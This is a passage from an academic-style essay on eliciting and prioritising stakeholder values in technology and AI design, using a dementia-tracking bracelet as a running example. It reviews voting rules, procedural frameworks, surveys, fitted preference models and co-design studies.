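- **Supervaluationism.** When a term is vague, the team drops an option that is worse under every reasonable reading of it. A live map that secretly sends the wearer's routes to an advertiser is worse for privacy than a plain live map under all three of van de Poel's conceptions.
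- **Maximality.** The team keeps any option that no other option clearly beats, even if it can't show that the option is best. The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen.

A team may end up with a shortlist it cannot rank. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par" and argues that a person or group can rationally choose between them by committing to one. A care provider might commit to being the kind of provider that leaves ordinary walks private. But it is far from clear that the provider is entitled to make that commitment, since the wearer has to live with it.

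### Adding up preferences

People who favour aggregation would avoid much of this argument about values by counting preferences. Carers and wearers can accept a voting rule without agreeing on what privacy means or how to weigh it. Each person counts once, everyone knows the rule in advance, anyone can check the result, and the process ends. These are advantages over a meeting in which the most confident carer does most of the talking.

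One well-known reply comes from mathematics. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The group's order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person's ranking may always decide the outcome. Supporters of voting can answer that people may still agree on which condition to relax. (The next section covers the counting rules themselves.)

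Arrow's result applies to combining different rankings of designs by safety, privacy and cost, just as it does to combining voters' rankings. An engineer can escape it by scoring all three values on a common scale, but they may be incommensurable, meaning that no such scale exists.

Van de Poel raises a different problem, which is that what people consider important may not be morally valuable. Some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age. Likewise, a vote could show that most carers prefer a tracker hidden in a shoe, but not that hiding it is acceptable.

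### Settling it by a fair procedure

De Fine Licht gives voting a smaller role, after public reasoning. When fundamental values conflict and no principle ranks them, a fair process should give the outcome its authority, an idea the philosopher John Rawls called pure procedural justice.

De Fine Licht sets six conditions for such a process. The institution must publish its decisions and reasons. Participants must argue from evidence and principles that others have reason to accept, rather than from self-interest alone. The process must include people whom the decision affects indirectly, and seek out groups that institutions usually leave out. Participants must cooperate on fair terms, with help for those who are unused to this kind of argument. People must be able to appeal against decisions and have them revised, and an outside body must enforce the other conditions. Such a process is attractive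 because it gives people who lose a reason to accept the result, since they had a hearing, were told why they lost and can reopen the matter.

The worked example is BÄR, an AI tool at the Swedish Public Employment Service. It estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work and classes them as too close to the job market for a support programme, suited to the programme, or too far from the job market. Caseworkers formally decide, but they are instructed to follow the tool in most cases. Its neural network was 68 per cent accurate, against 66 per cent for a simpler model that is easier to explain. Swedish authorities must by law justify decisions about individuals, so De Fine Licht presents this as a conflict between accuracy and explanation.

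But the agency had also tried combining a decision tree with six simple linear models, which people could interpret and which reached 74 per cent. On those figures, the combination was easier to interpret than the neural network and scored higher, so the agency could have settled that conflict without a committee. De Fine Licht says a proper use of the framework might have favoured this model. He also suggests the agency might still have had reasons to prefer the neural network, because the government had told agencies to adopt AI and it was unclear whether such simple models counted. Being seen to use AI looks like a separate demand, and a good elicitation exercise would have listed it separately.

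A conflict over fairness is harder to remove. In an invented example, two groups each contain 100 jobseekers. In group A, 60 will find work soon, and in group B, 30 will. A tool labels people "near the job market", with the same error rates in both groups. It correctly labels 80 per cent of those who will find work soon and wrongly labels 20 per cent of those who won't.

| | Correctly labelled "near" | Wrongly labelled "near" | Share of "near" labels that are right |
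|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 8 | 86 per cent |
| Group B | 24 | 14 | 63 per cent |

A "near" label means less support, and it is wrong far more often in group B. If the agency adjusts the tool so that the label is equally reliable in both groups, the error rates will differ instead. Mathematicians have proved that, when groups differ in this way, an imperfect tool cannot meet all the common definitions of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose a definition.

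For choices like this one, De Fine Licht proposes a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, unions, employers, lawyers and technical experts, with published minutes, public hearings and an appeals process. The agency had none of this when it introduced BÄR, so the case illustrates how the procedure might apply without testing how well it works. De Fine Licht's *AI in Public Decision‐Making* lists cognitive biases, institutional inertia and political trade-offs among the difficulties of putting a similar framework into practice.

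A deeper objection is that the conditions can favour some demands before discussion starts. In the Swedish example, every argument has to refer to official values such as democracy and legality. A lawyer will find that easier than a jobseeker who just doesn't want a machine to judge them. De Fine Licht partly answers this by allowing people's experiences, such as oppression, to change how much weight a reason gets. But somebody still has to decide whether a jobseeker's discomfort is a relevant reason.

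### Keeping disagreement visible

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that some conflicts have no rational solution, and she doubts that even a fair procedure could produce agreement on them. In her agonistic view of democracy, a healthy politics lets opponents treat one another as legitimate adversaries instead of enemies. Carl DiSalvo applied this idea to design, arguing that designers can help people contest political arrangements. Erling Björgvinsson, Pelle Ehn and Per-Anders Hillgren, who worked with community groups in the Swedish city of Malmö, argued that participatory design should make room for lasting disagreement and not always aim for consensus.

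Agonists argue persuasively that consensus can conceal disagreement. If a wearer gives in because they depend on their daughter, the minutes may record an agreement. Recording the objection lets that wearer, or the next one, raise it again.

One objection to leaving the disagreement open is that a bracelet has to ship with some setting. If the argument about the live map never ends, the default stays in force, and whoever chose it gets their way without having to defend it. Agonists can accept provisional decisions as long as people can reopen them. This answer is reasonable for software that a company can update, but weaker for a decision that is hard to reverse, such as implanting a chip.

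Thys, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating AI Boundaries Through Participatory Futuring*, criticise value sensitive design for assuming that better requirements can reconcile conflicts. This criticism is too sweeping, because Friedman and colleagues, in *Eight grand challenges*, include the statement that some value tensions are "simply not resolvable" and concede that value sensitive design has done too little to conceptualise incommensurability. However, value sensitive design has not provided much of a method for handling such tensions.

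### Participatory Boundary Negotiation

Thys and colleagues propose such a method, called Participatory Boundary Negotiation. The boundaries set what an AI system may do, under what conditions, and who decides. They illustrate it with a university that is considering AI for grading. The example is hypothetical and the method is untested, as they report no trial with students or staff. They wrote the paper for a workshop organised by Jansen, Sankaran and colleagues, who asked in *Mapping the Responsible Democratization of Generative AI through Participatory Futuring* for position papers of up to four pages.

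The first stage is grounding in practice. Students, instructors and administrators map how grading works now and who has authority over it. They also help create the scenarios for the next stage, so that researchers don't simply bring in their own.

The participants then explore four futures, adapted from the work of the futurist Jim Dator. In "continued growth", AI grades every assignment. In "collapse", the university has banned it completely after incidents of bias. In "discipline", a review board approves each use, and in "transformation", each department sets its own limits. The scenarios are meant to provoke people into stating their fears and red lines, not to predict the future. In the example, instructors fear losing their skills, students worry about fairness, and administrators want a system that can handle large numbers. Because one of the scenarios is a ban, people can also say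 that they don't want AI at all, an option that few participatory projects offer.

Next comes a diagnosis of each conflict, using categories adapted from Donald Schön and Martin Rein's work on policy disputes.

| Diagnosis | What people disagree about | Grading example | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolvable | Priorities, within a shared view of the issue | Using AI for objective or subjective grading | A technical solution |
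| Constitutive | Incompatible views of what the activity is for | Whether assessment should develop judgement or measure competencies | Negotiation towards a provisional agreement |
| Authority | Whose interpretation counts | Who decides the limits on AI in teaching | An explicit arrangement of power |

In the last stage, mixed groups sort cards describing possible uses of AI into green (permitted), yellow (conditional) and red (prohibited). AI grading of multiple-choice tests is green. AI suggestions for essay feedback are yellow because an instructor must review them and be able to override them, and students must know that AI is involved. Some participants choose red for AI-generated final grades and others choose yellow, and the group records the disagreement.

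The diagnosis is the most useful part of the proposal, because without it a team could waste months looking for a technical solution to a dispute about authority. It is also the most open to abuse. Administrators could label the argument over final grades "resolvable" and hand it to engineers, even if instructors think it concerns the purpose of a university. Thys and colleagues don't explain who makes the diagnosis or what happens if people dispute it. The choice of futures could also steer people toward "transformation", the future with varied local limits, because it may look sensible next to a total ban and unrestricted automation. That future is also the closest to what the method itself produces.

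Thys and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee fair outcomes where power is unequal, and that it needs an organisation willing to let people contest its use of AI. The university would also still have to decide whether AI may issue final grades next term. A card that is red for some people and yellow for others doesn't settle that question, although it shows the decision-maker who will object.

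### Whether elicitation can be kept apart from prioritisation

All four positions assume that somebody has already found out what people want, but finding this out favours some demands over others. Friedman and colleagues note that researchers decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order and in what way, and that their concepts affect what they collect. The wording of a question also affects the answer. If an interviewer asks a carer "How quickly would you want to know that your father is lost?", the answer will probably be about speed. "Who should be able to see where your father walks?" is more likely to bring up privacy. A team with time for only one of these questions favours one value before anyone starts ranking the demands.

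Even a team that asks both has to decide which answers to keep. Van de Poel makes elicitation the first step of design, but he doesn't want designers to accept stakeholders' values without question. He suggests that people examine together whether there are good moral reasons for each value, and stay open to values nobody mentioned. This could rightly keep a demand for racial discrimination off the list of requirements, but it also means some prioritisation happens during elicitation.

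There is still a good case for separating the search for conflicts from the ranking of demands as far as possible. De Fine Licht's framework has an institution define its values and document conflicts before it eliminates any option, and then keep an "ethical audit trail" of its reasons. If wearers object to the live map and lose, the record shows that somebody overruled them, and they can appeal. If the interviewer never asked about the map, nobody will know there is anything to appeal. Separation also lets different people do the two jobs, which helps because a researcher who knows which feature management wants, and who will have to defend the final ranking, may stop asking questions too early. Van den Hoven and colleagues' argument also implies that engineers are more likely to look for a new design while a conflict is unresolved.

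The first argument for admitting that finding demands and ranking them overlap is honesty. If a company presents its list of demands as neutral, the researchers' choices get an authority they haven't earned, and people whom the researchers left out will find the list harder to challenge. Finishing the list before setting priorities can also make it worse, because people often discover what they want when they face a choice. The German jurors' view on freedom of movement, for example, emerged only at the drafting stage. In Thys and colleagues' card sorting, participants state the conditions for using AI while they are deciding whether to permit it. A team that refused to reopen its list afterwards would lose those conditions.

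These two arguments are more compatible than they look. A team can record what people said separately from what it decided, and have someone other than the interviewers make the decision, while still acknowledging that the interviews weren't neutral. It can also try out a ranking, show stakeholders the result and revise the list, as long as it keeps the earlier version. The tracker team would record whom it left out, the exact questions it asked and any demand it rejected on moral grounds. It could also have a second interviewer ask a few more carers and wearers different questions. If new conflicts turned up, the first list probably depended a good deal on how the team had asked.

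## Surveys and forced choices

A survey lets a team put the same question to hundreds of people, far more than it could interview. The answers can show how common a position is and whether groups differ, which the small studies of dementia trackers could not. But respondents can answer only what the team thought to ask, in the format it chose.

### Ratings, rankings and pairwise comparisons

A rating survey asks people to score each item separately, for example from 1 for "not important" to 5 for "extremely important". The scores show roughly how strongly someone feels, but they also allow two items to matter equally, which makes ratings poor at exposing conflicts. A carer can give safety, privacy and low price a 5 each, and the tracker company still won't know which one she would give up. People also use scales differently, so one person's 4 may mean the same as another's 5.

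A ranking forces people to put the options in order, but it doesn't record how strongly they prefer one to another. A carer who slightly prefers always-on tracking to tracking that the wearer can pause gives the same ranking as a carer who thinks a pause button could kill her father. A ranking also doesn't show whether a person finds any of the options acceptable, since someone who dislikes them all still has to rank one first.

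In a pairwise comparison, people choose between two options, usually for many different pairs. Each question resembles a real decision and makes people trade one thing for another. A single answer shows only which option a person prefers, but from a few dozen answers a researcher can estimate how much weight the person places on each feature of the options. The person never stated those weights, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on the researcher's assumptions about how people choose.

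### What AI practitioners and the public put first

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, combined several of these formats. They surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI) and 175 AI practitioners. They excluded everyone who failed more than one attention check, which left 516, 607 and 140 people for the analysis.

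Respondents first picked the five most important values from a list of 12, which the researchers had drawn mostly from published AI ethics guidelines. They then rated some of these values for systems that predict disease for a clinic and loan repayment for a bank, and for others that match advertisements to viewers and recommend films. Finally, they chose which of two conflicting values developers should prioritise. Each value came with a short explanation. Pilot tests had shown that people didn't understand "non-maleficence", so the researchers replaced it with "safety".

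In the census-matched sample, 76 per cent put safety among their five values, and more than 60 per cent picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. On average they also rated the values as less important than the public did, most clearly for privacy, safety and performance. A development team that consults only its own members could therefore misjudge what the public wants.

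The practitioners were also more liberal (52 per cent, against 26 per cent of the census-matched sample), and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 27 per cent of the difference over fairness. People who reported experiences of discrimination didn't rate fairness higher than others did. Group membership predicted individual answers poorly. The sample, the scenario and all the background variables together explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in ratings, and 3 to 8 per cent of the variation in choices between conflicting values. Most of the remaining variation must be disagreement within groups, or noise.

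The way practitioners were recruited weakens the comparison. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey on responsible AI may care more about fairness than their colleagues.

When values conflicted, all three samples put safety ahead of autonomy. Most people also put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, and this choice depended a good deal on the application. Across the samples, people favoured performance for the clinic and the film service, and fairness for the bank and the advertiser.

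Jakesch and colleagues warn that people's preferences don't settle what developers ought to do, so the result on safety and autonomy wouldn't by itself justify the tracker company's always-on tracking. None of their scenarios involved tracking people, either. They also gave every respondent the same explanation of autonomy, that a system should preserve or increase people's control over their lives. They acknowledge that they didn't explore how groups interpret the values or which values people would have added. They suggest a more modest use for such results, asking developers to justify going against a widely held preference.

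### Fitting a model to each person

A survey about general values leaves developers to work out what the answers mean for their system. Some researchers have tried to solve this problem by turning each person's choices into a small model used to vote on their behalf. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) did this with 18.25 million pairwise comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

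Their model assumes that a person gives each option a score by multiplying its features by personal weights and adding up the results. It also adds some random variation, because people aren't perfectly consistent. If β stands for the weights and x and y for the features of two options, the probability that the person chooses x is

P(x over y) = Φ(β · (x − y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Software then searches for the weights that best fit the person's answers.

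Suppose a volunteer for a food charity has to say which of two pantries should get a donation. The volunteer's fitted weights are +2 for local poverty and −1 for travel time, both measured from 0 to 1. Pantry A has poverty of 0.3 and travel time of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Pantry B has 0.6 for both, so it scores 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. Under the model, the volunteer would choose B about 58 per cent of the time with this lead of 0.2, and about 84 per cent of the time with a lead of 1.

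The sum cannot represent incommensurable values. If someone thinks that no gain in safety could justify secret tracking, the model will assign secrecy a large negative weight for that person, but a large enough gain in safety can still outweigh it.

### WeBuildAI and the food charity

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried the approach with people who had a stake in the result. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. The charity's staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients and spread the food more fairly, but fairer allocation might mean longer drives for volunteers.

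The study had 23 participants (counting a couple who took part together as one): three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, which ran over about a year. The researchers chose the eight factors that stakeholders had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed: travel time, the size of the recipient organisation, local access to food, local income, local poverty, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations and the type of food. The comparisons therefore left out any concern that lacked reliable data, however much it mattered to someone.

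Each participant spent an hour answering 40 to 50 randomly generated comparisons while thinking aloud, and the researchers fitted a model to the answers. Participants could then write their own scoring rule, giving points to each factor, and 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the fitted model. The researchers tested the fitted models and the handwritten rules on 50 new comparisons. For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted 83 per cent of choices on average and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. Guessing would get about 50 per cent right. The fitted model predicted 94 per cent of one participant's answers but only 56 per cent of another's.

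Ten of the 15 who finished chose the fitted model as the better statement of their beliefs, and five chose their own rule. One man from a recipient organisation preferred his rule because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. His rule predicted 76 per cent of his answers, and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. A staff member found that comparisons made her think about daily practicalities such as travel time, while writing a rule led her to favour poverty and income. She eventually chose the fitted model, but a team that had used only one format would not have known that her priorities depended on the format.

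The participants learned most from seeing one another's models. Some volunteers cared most about short drives, as staff had assumed, but others gave recipients' needs equal weight, and one staff member concluded that the charity had probably been hearing mainly from the volunteers who complained. Staff also found that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. All of this came out before the models were used to vote, so a team could use the method to find conflicts without going on to the voting.

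Lee and colleagues then used the Borda count to combine the models. If there are m options, each voter gives m − 1 points to their favourite, m − 2 to the next and so on down to 0, and the option with the most points wins. For every donation, each person's model ranked all the possible recipients, the software added up the points, and a staff member made the final choice from the top 12. Procaccia (2026), a co-author, teaches this approach at Harvard as "virtual democracy".

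All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each person from a recipient organisation had 3. The people who eat the food had no votes, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people and that most of them knew little about how it operated.

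In a simulation on 1,760 past donations, the combined model spread food more evenly than the staff had and sent more of it to poorer areas. The median drive also fell, from 6.15 miles to 5.5. So the feared conflict between fairness and short drives came at least partly from the habits of busy staff, who tended to pick recipients they remembered. The simulation couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

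### A Borda count on the tracker

Suppose the tracker company asks five carers and four wearers to rank three options: always-on tracking, tracking that the wearer can pause, and no tracking. Every carer ranks them in that order, and every wearer ranks them in reverse. A first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

| Who answers | Always-on | Pausable | No tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
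| Five carers, four wearers | 10 + 0 = **10** | 5 + 4 = **9** | 0 + 8 = **8** |
| Four carers, five wearers | 8 + 0 = **8** | 4 + 5 = **9** | 0 + 10 = **10** |

With five carers, always-on tracking wins even though every wearer ranks it last. If the company replaces one carer with one wearer, the winner becomes no tracking, which every carer ranks last. The result changes only because the company recruited a different mix of people, since nobody has changed their mind.

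In general, c carers and w wearers give always-on tracking 2c points, pausable tracking c + w and no tracking 2w. Pausable tracking always scores halfway between the other two, so it can never win outright, however many people the company recruits. Fixing each group's share of the votes, as the food charity did, doesn't help much. Equal shares produce a three-way tie, and with unequal shares, whoever set them has chosen the winner.

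The choice also depends on how the benefits to different people are combined. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two people and two possible actions. The first action is worth 3 to one person and 0 to the other, while the second is worth 1 to each. A decision-maker who adds up the benefits prefers the first, but one who looks after the worse-off person prefers the second. If the company treated Borda points as a rough measure of benefit and looked after the worse-off, it would choose pausable tracking with either set of respondents, because that option gives nobody 0.

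Whoever writes the list of options has even more influence. Suppose the company adds the bracelet that signals only at a boundary, and all nine people rank it second. With four options, the ranks are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from first to last. The boundary signal gets 18 points and wins with either set of respondents, since its nearest rival gets 15. The three-option survey could not have revealed this design or shown that everyone would accept it.

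A longer list can also distort the result. Suppose the four carers and five wearers, who together chose no tracking, are also offered a second always-on bracelet with a shorter battery life, and everyone ranks it immediately below the ordinary one. Always-on tracking now gets 17 points and no tracking gets 15. Adding the inferior bracelet changes the winner because it pushes no tracking further down the carers' lists. The Borda count therefore breaks Arrow's condition about pairs of options.

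No counting rule can recover the reasons behind a ranking. One wearer may put no tracking first because his family will reproach him if they see a record of his walks to the lake. Another may put it first because a bracelet reminds her of her diagnosis. Deleting past locations might satisfy him, and she might accept a tracker that looks like an ordinary watch, but their answers are identical. A ranking also doesn't show whether someone has a mild preference or would refuse to wear the device at all. Value dams are meant to catch that kind of strong opposition.

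The problem of outvoted minorities grows when a system uses the same weights repeatedly. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study what happens when developers average people's fitted weights into one set. If 55 per cent of people have one set of weights and 45 per cent have exactly the opposite, the system produces the majority's ranking every time. They propose choosing the weights that minimise the sum of squared angles to each person's own weights. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the cases that come up, a group making up 45 per cent of the population will then agree with at least 45 per cent of the pairwise orderings in the long run.

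When the researchers tried several rules on real data, including the food charity's, people's weights were so similar that every rule treated minorities proportionately. The rules gave different results only when the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more. The food charity was therefore a fairly easy case, and Lee and colleagues say they don't know how their method would work with polarised opinions. Proportionality over many decisions would not help the tracker's wearers much if the company makes only one decision about which bracelet to sell.

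### Answers that change from day to day

All these calculations treat a person's answer as fixed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependants and their time on the waiting list. Participants had up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, with the patients and features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats.

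The researchers ran the experiment twice and analysed answers from 19 people the first time and 52 the second. People almost never changed their answers when the case was obvious. On controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. This is far from random, since a person tossing a coin would do so nearly half the time. Still, only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six repeated cases.

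Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the larger experiment, they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, and they changed more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This makes it harder to fit a model, because these close cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Some participants may have had no preference between the patients, although the choice would matter to a real patient.

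Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible comparisons, and models of two different people on about 74 per cent. The gap is small, though some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, the models agreed only 88 per cent of the time.

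In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people completed at least three of five sessions, and 132 completed all five. On average, they changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. The 404 were about a third of those who had passed the attention checks, so they may have been unusually patient or interested.

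Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should ignore a change caused by tiredness and respect one that came from clearer thinking, but can't tell which it was from a record of choices. They conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that one session may be enough when preferences are clear or little is at stake, but that a policy on something as grave as kidney allocation shouldn't be based on a survey that never repeats its questions.

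Both studies used lay people with no stake in the outcome, and neither tested wearers or carers, but changes on this scale could easily decide a close vote. In the count with five carers and four wearers, suppose one carer has a bad argument with her father about the bracelet and today prefers pausable to always-on tracking. Pausable tracking rises to 10 points and always-on falls to 9, so the winner changes. If the company had asked everyone twice, it would have known that the result was fragile.

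### When people like none of the choices

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than unstable answers or bad counting rules. Their example is San Francisco's school system, which in 2011 began using an algorithm to assign children to schools based on families' ranked lists. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018 families were widely dissatisfied, schools remained segregated, and the school board voted to redesign the system.

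Robertson and Salehi think the system rested on three mistaken assumptions. One was that families already had fixed preferences among the schools. Parents had to research up to 72 elementary schools, and they relied heavily on what other parents in their circle said. White, better-off parents said their peers strongly preferred the same few schools. Parents with little time learned less, but an algorithm can't distinguish a well-researched list from a hurried one.

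The system also treated a ranking as containing everything relevant about what a family needs. A parent without a car might rank a nearby school first because no bus goes to the school they would prefer. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities to get a decent education. Parents couldn't express that demand by ranking the existing schools. Many parents communicated with the district only through their rankings, so the district might never have learned what they needed.

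Finally, the system assumed that satisfying as many individual preferences as possible is good for everyone as a group. But the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice, so a more efficient algorithm would not have desegregated them.

People who design elicitation methods can reasonably reply that an algorithm needs numbers from somewhere, and that developers will set them alone if stakeholders don't help. Lee and colleagues accept that numbers lose nuance, but they took their factors from interviews, let people write rules directly, showed participants the resulting models and left the final decision to a human. Robertson and Salehi themselves cite this project as evidence that collecting preferences can build trust when participants have fairly equal power and resources. They also suggest better formats for schools, in which families could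 weight factors such as distance and language programmes, or help to decide which children get priority. A follow-up by Robertson, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, treats the "preference language" in which people state what they want as something to design with care, because it affects how they can take part.

This reply works well against the complaint that rankings are crude, but less well against the complaint that someone else wrote the list. Even at the food charity, participants could say how much travel time should count, but could not use the comparisons to propose paying the drivers. Some online platforms, covered in a later section, make the list less fixed by letting participants write the statements that others vote on. Equal power is a harder condition to meet, because a volunteer can stop driving for a charity more easily than a wearer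 can defy a carer.

A tracker survey could still improve on the nine-person ranking with little extra effort. It could add a "none of these" option, ask whether people would wear each bracelet, and report carers' and wearers' answers separately. It could also let respondents explain their answers, as Jakesch and colleagues did for every rating. The explanations would help only if someone read them before finalizing the list of designs, and a wearer who struggles with forms might leave the box empty.

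## Interviews, workshops and co-design

Interviewers and workshop facilitators can ask about what people leave unsaid, which nobody can do when a survey respondent leaves the comment box empty. Interviews, workshops and co-design sessions, in which stakeholders help to make the design, can draw out demands that people don't volunteer, either because they have never put them into words or because someone important would disapprove. But a facilitator who can follow up an answer can also steer it. Most of the researchers below worked with fewer than 50 people, so their studies, like the small tracker studies, can't show how common a conflict is.

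### Asking why, and asking about real incidents

In a value-oriented interview, the interviewer asks what a person would accept, asks why, and then follows up on the reasons. One "why" was enough for the older person who objected to the home video system, but a first reason can mislead. If a wearer of the tracking bracelet says he doesn't want people knowing where he goes, a designer might encrypt the location data. He mentions his daughter, who would tell him off about the lake, only when the interviewer asks which people he means. Encryption wouldn't address his concern, because she could still see the map.

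People seldom talk about their lives in terms of values, so someone usually has to translate what they say into those terms. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025) that workshop participants told personal stories, which the facilitator turned into value terms and checked with them where possible. The wearer's remark about the lake could be labelled privacy, autonomy or dignity, and each label points to a different design. If the notes keep his words next to the label, a colleague can spot a poor translation later. Repeated "why" questions can also feel like cross-examination, particularly when a doctor asks them, and someone who runs out of reasons may invent one.

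Starting from a real incident reduces that risk. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, worked with 12 people who used AI chatbots as research assistants. Two weeks before a workshop, the participants received a diary form for recording moments when the AI's response "didn't quite fit the situation". They noted what they had asked for, what they got, what they did about it and how it ended. In four workshops of about three hours each, they then discussed what had happened, why it mattered and what was at stake. The researchers gave them no list of values, to avoid influencing their answers.

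The participants experienced misalignment (a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people value) more as an unexpected response or a breakdown in a task or conversation than as an abstract ethical violation. They complained about invented sources, code fixes that didn't work, and mostly American material on anti-slavery movements. Some complaints had serious concerns behind them. One participant asked a chatbot for advice on handling distress among the people in a study, and it suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis went against the study's approach, which centres on lived experience. The participant first complained about bad research advice, and expressed concern for vulnerable people only in response to later questions.

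This suggests that "What went wrong?" is a better opening question than "Which of your values did the system violate?" But the researchers asked participants to record responses that didn't fit, which probably encouraged them to report breakdowns. The researchers also recruited through their own academic networks. A diary of responses works only for direct stakeholders, because someone like the friend whose address appears in the tracker's location log never gets a response to record.

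Arzberger and colleagues had participants use the diaries to design ways of dealing with misalignment. Some wanted sliders for trading one value against another, while others wanted help deciding when not to use the AI. Several participants said they wouldn't always want to correct or reflect on a bad response, which is also a demand and one that a team inviting constant feedback could easily miss.

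### Comics, storyboards and prototypes that provoke

People who have never seen inside an AI system find it hard to criticise its parts, so Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, drew the parts as comics. They studied an American county that could house fewer than half of its homeless people. The county had once used a questionnaire to decide whom to house first, with questions such as whether applicants had exchanged sex for money. Officials worried that the answers were unreliable and that the questions could retraumatise people.

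The county replaced the questionnaire with software that pulls an applicant's government records. It predicts how likely the person is, over the next 12 months without housing, to have more than four emergency room visits, at least one stay in a mental health hospital and at least one jail booking. The score, from 1 to 10, determines the person's place on the waiting lists. People no longer have to answer painful questions, but their scores depend on records that others have kept about them. Someone who avoids hospitals might be in great danger and still get a low score.

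The researchers met individually with county workers, housing service staff and people with experience of homelessness. They made eight comics, one for each part of the system's development, from defining the problem and choosing the data to collecting feedback. The first panels of each comic set up a decision, and the next was blank, with an open question. The researcher revealed the last panel, which showed what the county does, only after the participant had suggested something. If participants had seen the county's choice first, they might have thought it was the only option.

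Participants with no knowledge of AI criticised the system's objective, its data, its model and the way the county used it. They also said the comics had revealed hidden assumptions. The format also helps people who have difficulty reading, but whoever draws the first panels decides what the story is about. For example, a comic about which records to use presupposes that the county should score people. Kuo and colleagues partly avoided this by including a comic on how the county had defined the problem.

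A storyboard reverses the roles, because the participants draw the story. Utterberg Modén, Leino Lindell and colleagues (2024), in *The Challenge of Incorporating End-User Values into Design*, asked pairs of participants in Sweden to sketch how schools might use AI in future. The study involved 40 people: ten teachers, ten principals, ten students and ten pedagogical developers, who support schools in improving teaching. The researchers looked for tensions in what people said and drew, and found three:

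- Lessons tailored to each student could undermine the classroom as a place for working together.
- Monitoring by AI would save time, but teachers understand students better by talking to them.
- Data about students can be useful, but collecting it intrudes on their privacy.

They then built these tensions into three paper "provotypes" (provocative prototypes), which are meant to start an argument rather than work well. Participants criticised the provotypes and designed their own versions with paper, scissors and stencils.

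The participants insisted that no machine could replace a teacher's contact with students. Yet many were willing to let AI monitor progress, to a degree "bordering on surveillance", so that nobody fell behind. Utterberg Modén and colleagues suggest that the participants may have put good education for all above students' data privacy. But the researchers had recruited people with an interest in AI and organised the project around fairness, which may have made a tool for struggling students look especially attractive. A paper prototype, like a demonstration of a working model, may also discourage people from rejecting AI altogether.

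A facilitator can also make a prototype seem safer than it is. In *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025), people caring for relatives with dementia tried a support chatbot. The paper warns against treating their comfort with it as an endorsement of AI, because they used it under a researcher's guidance, when little was at stake.

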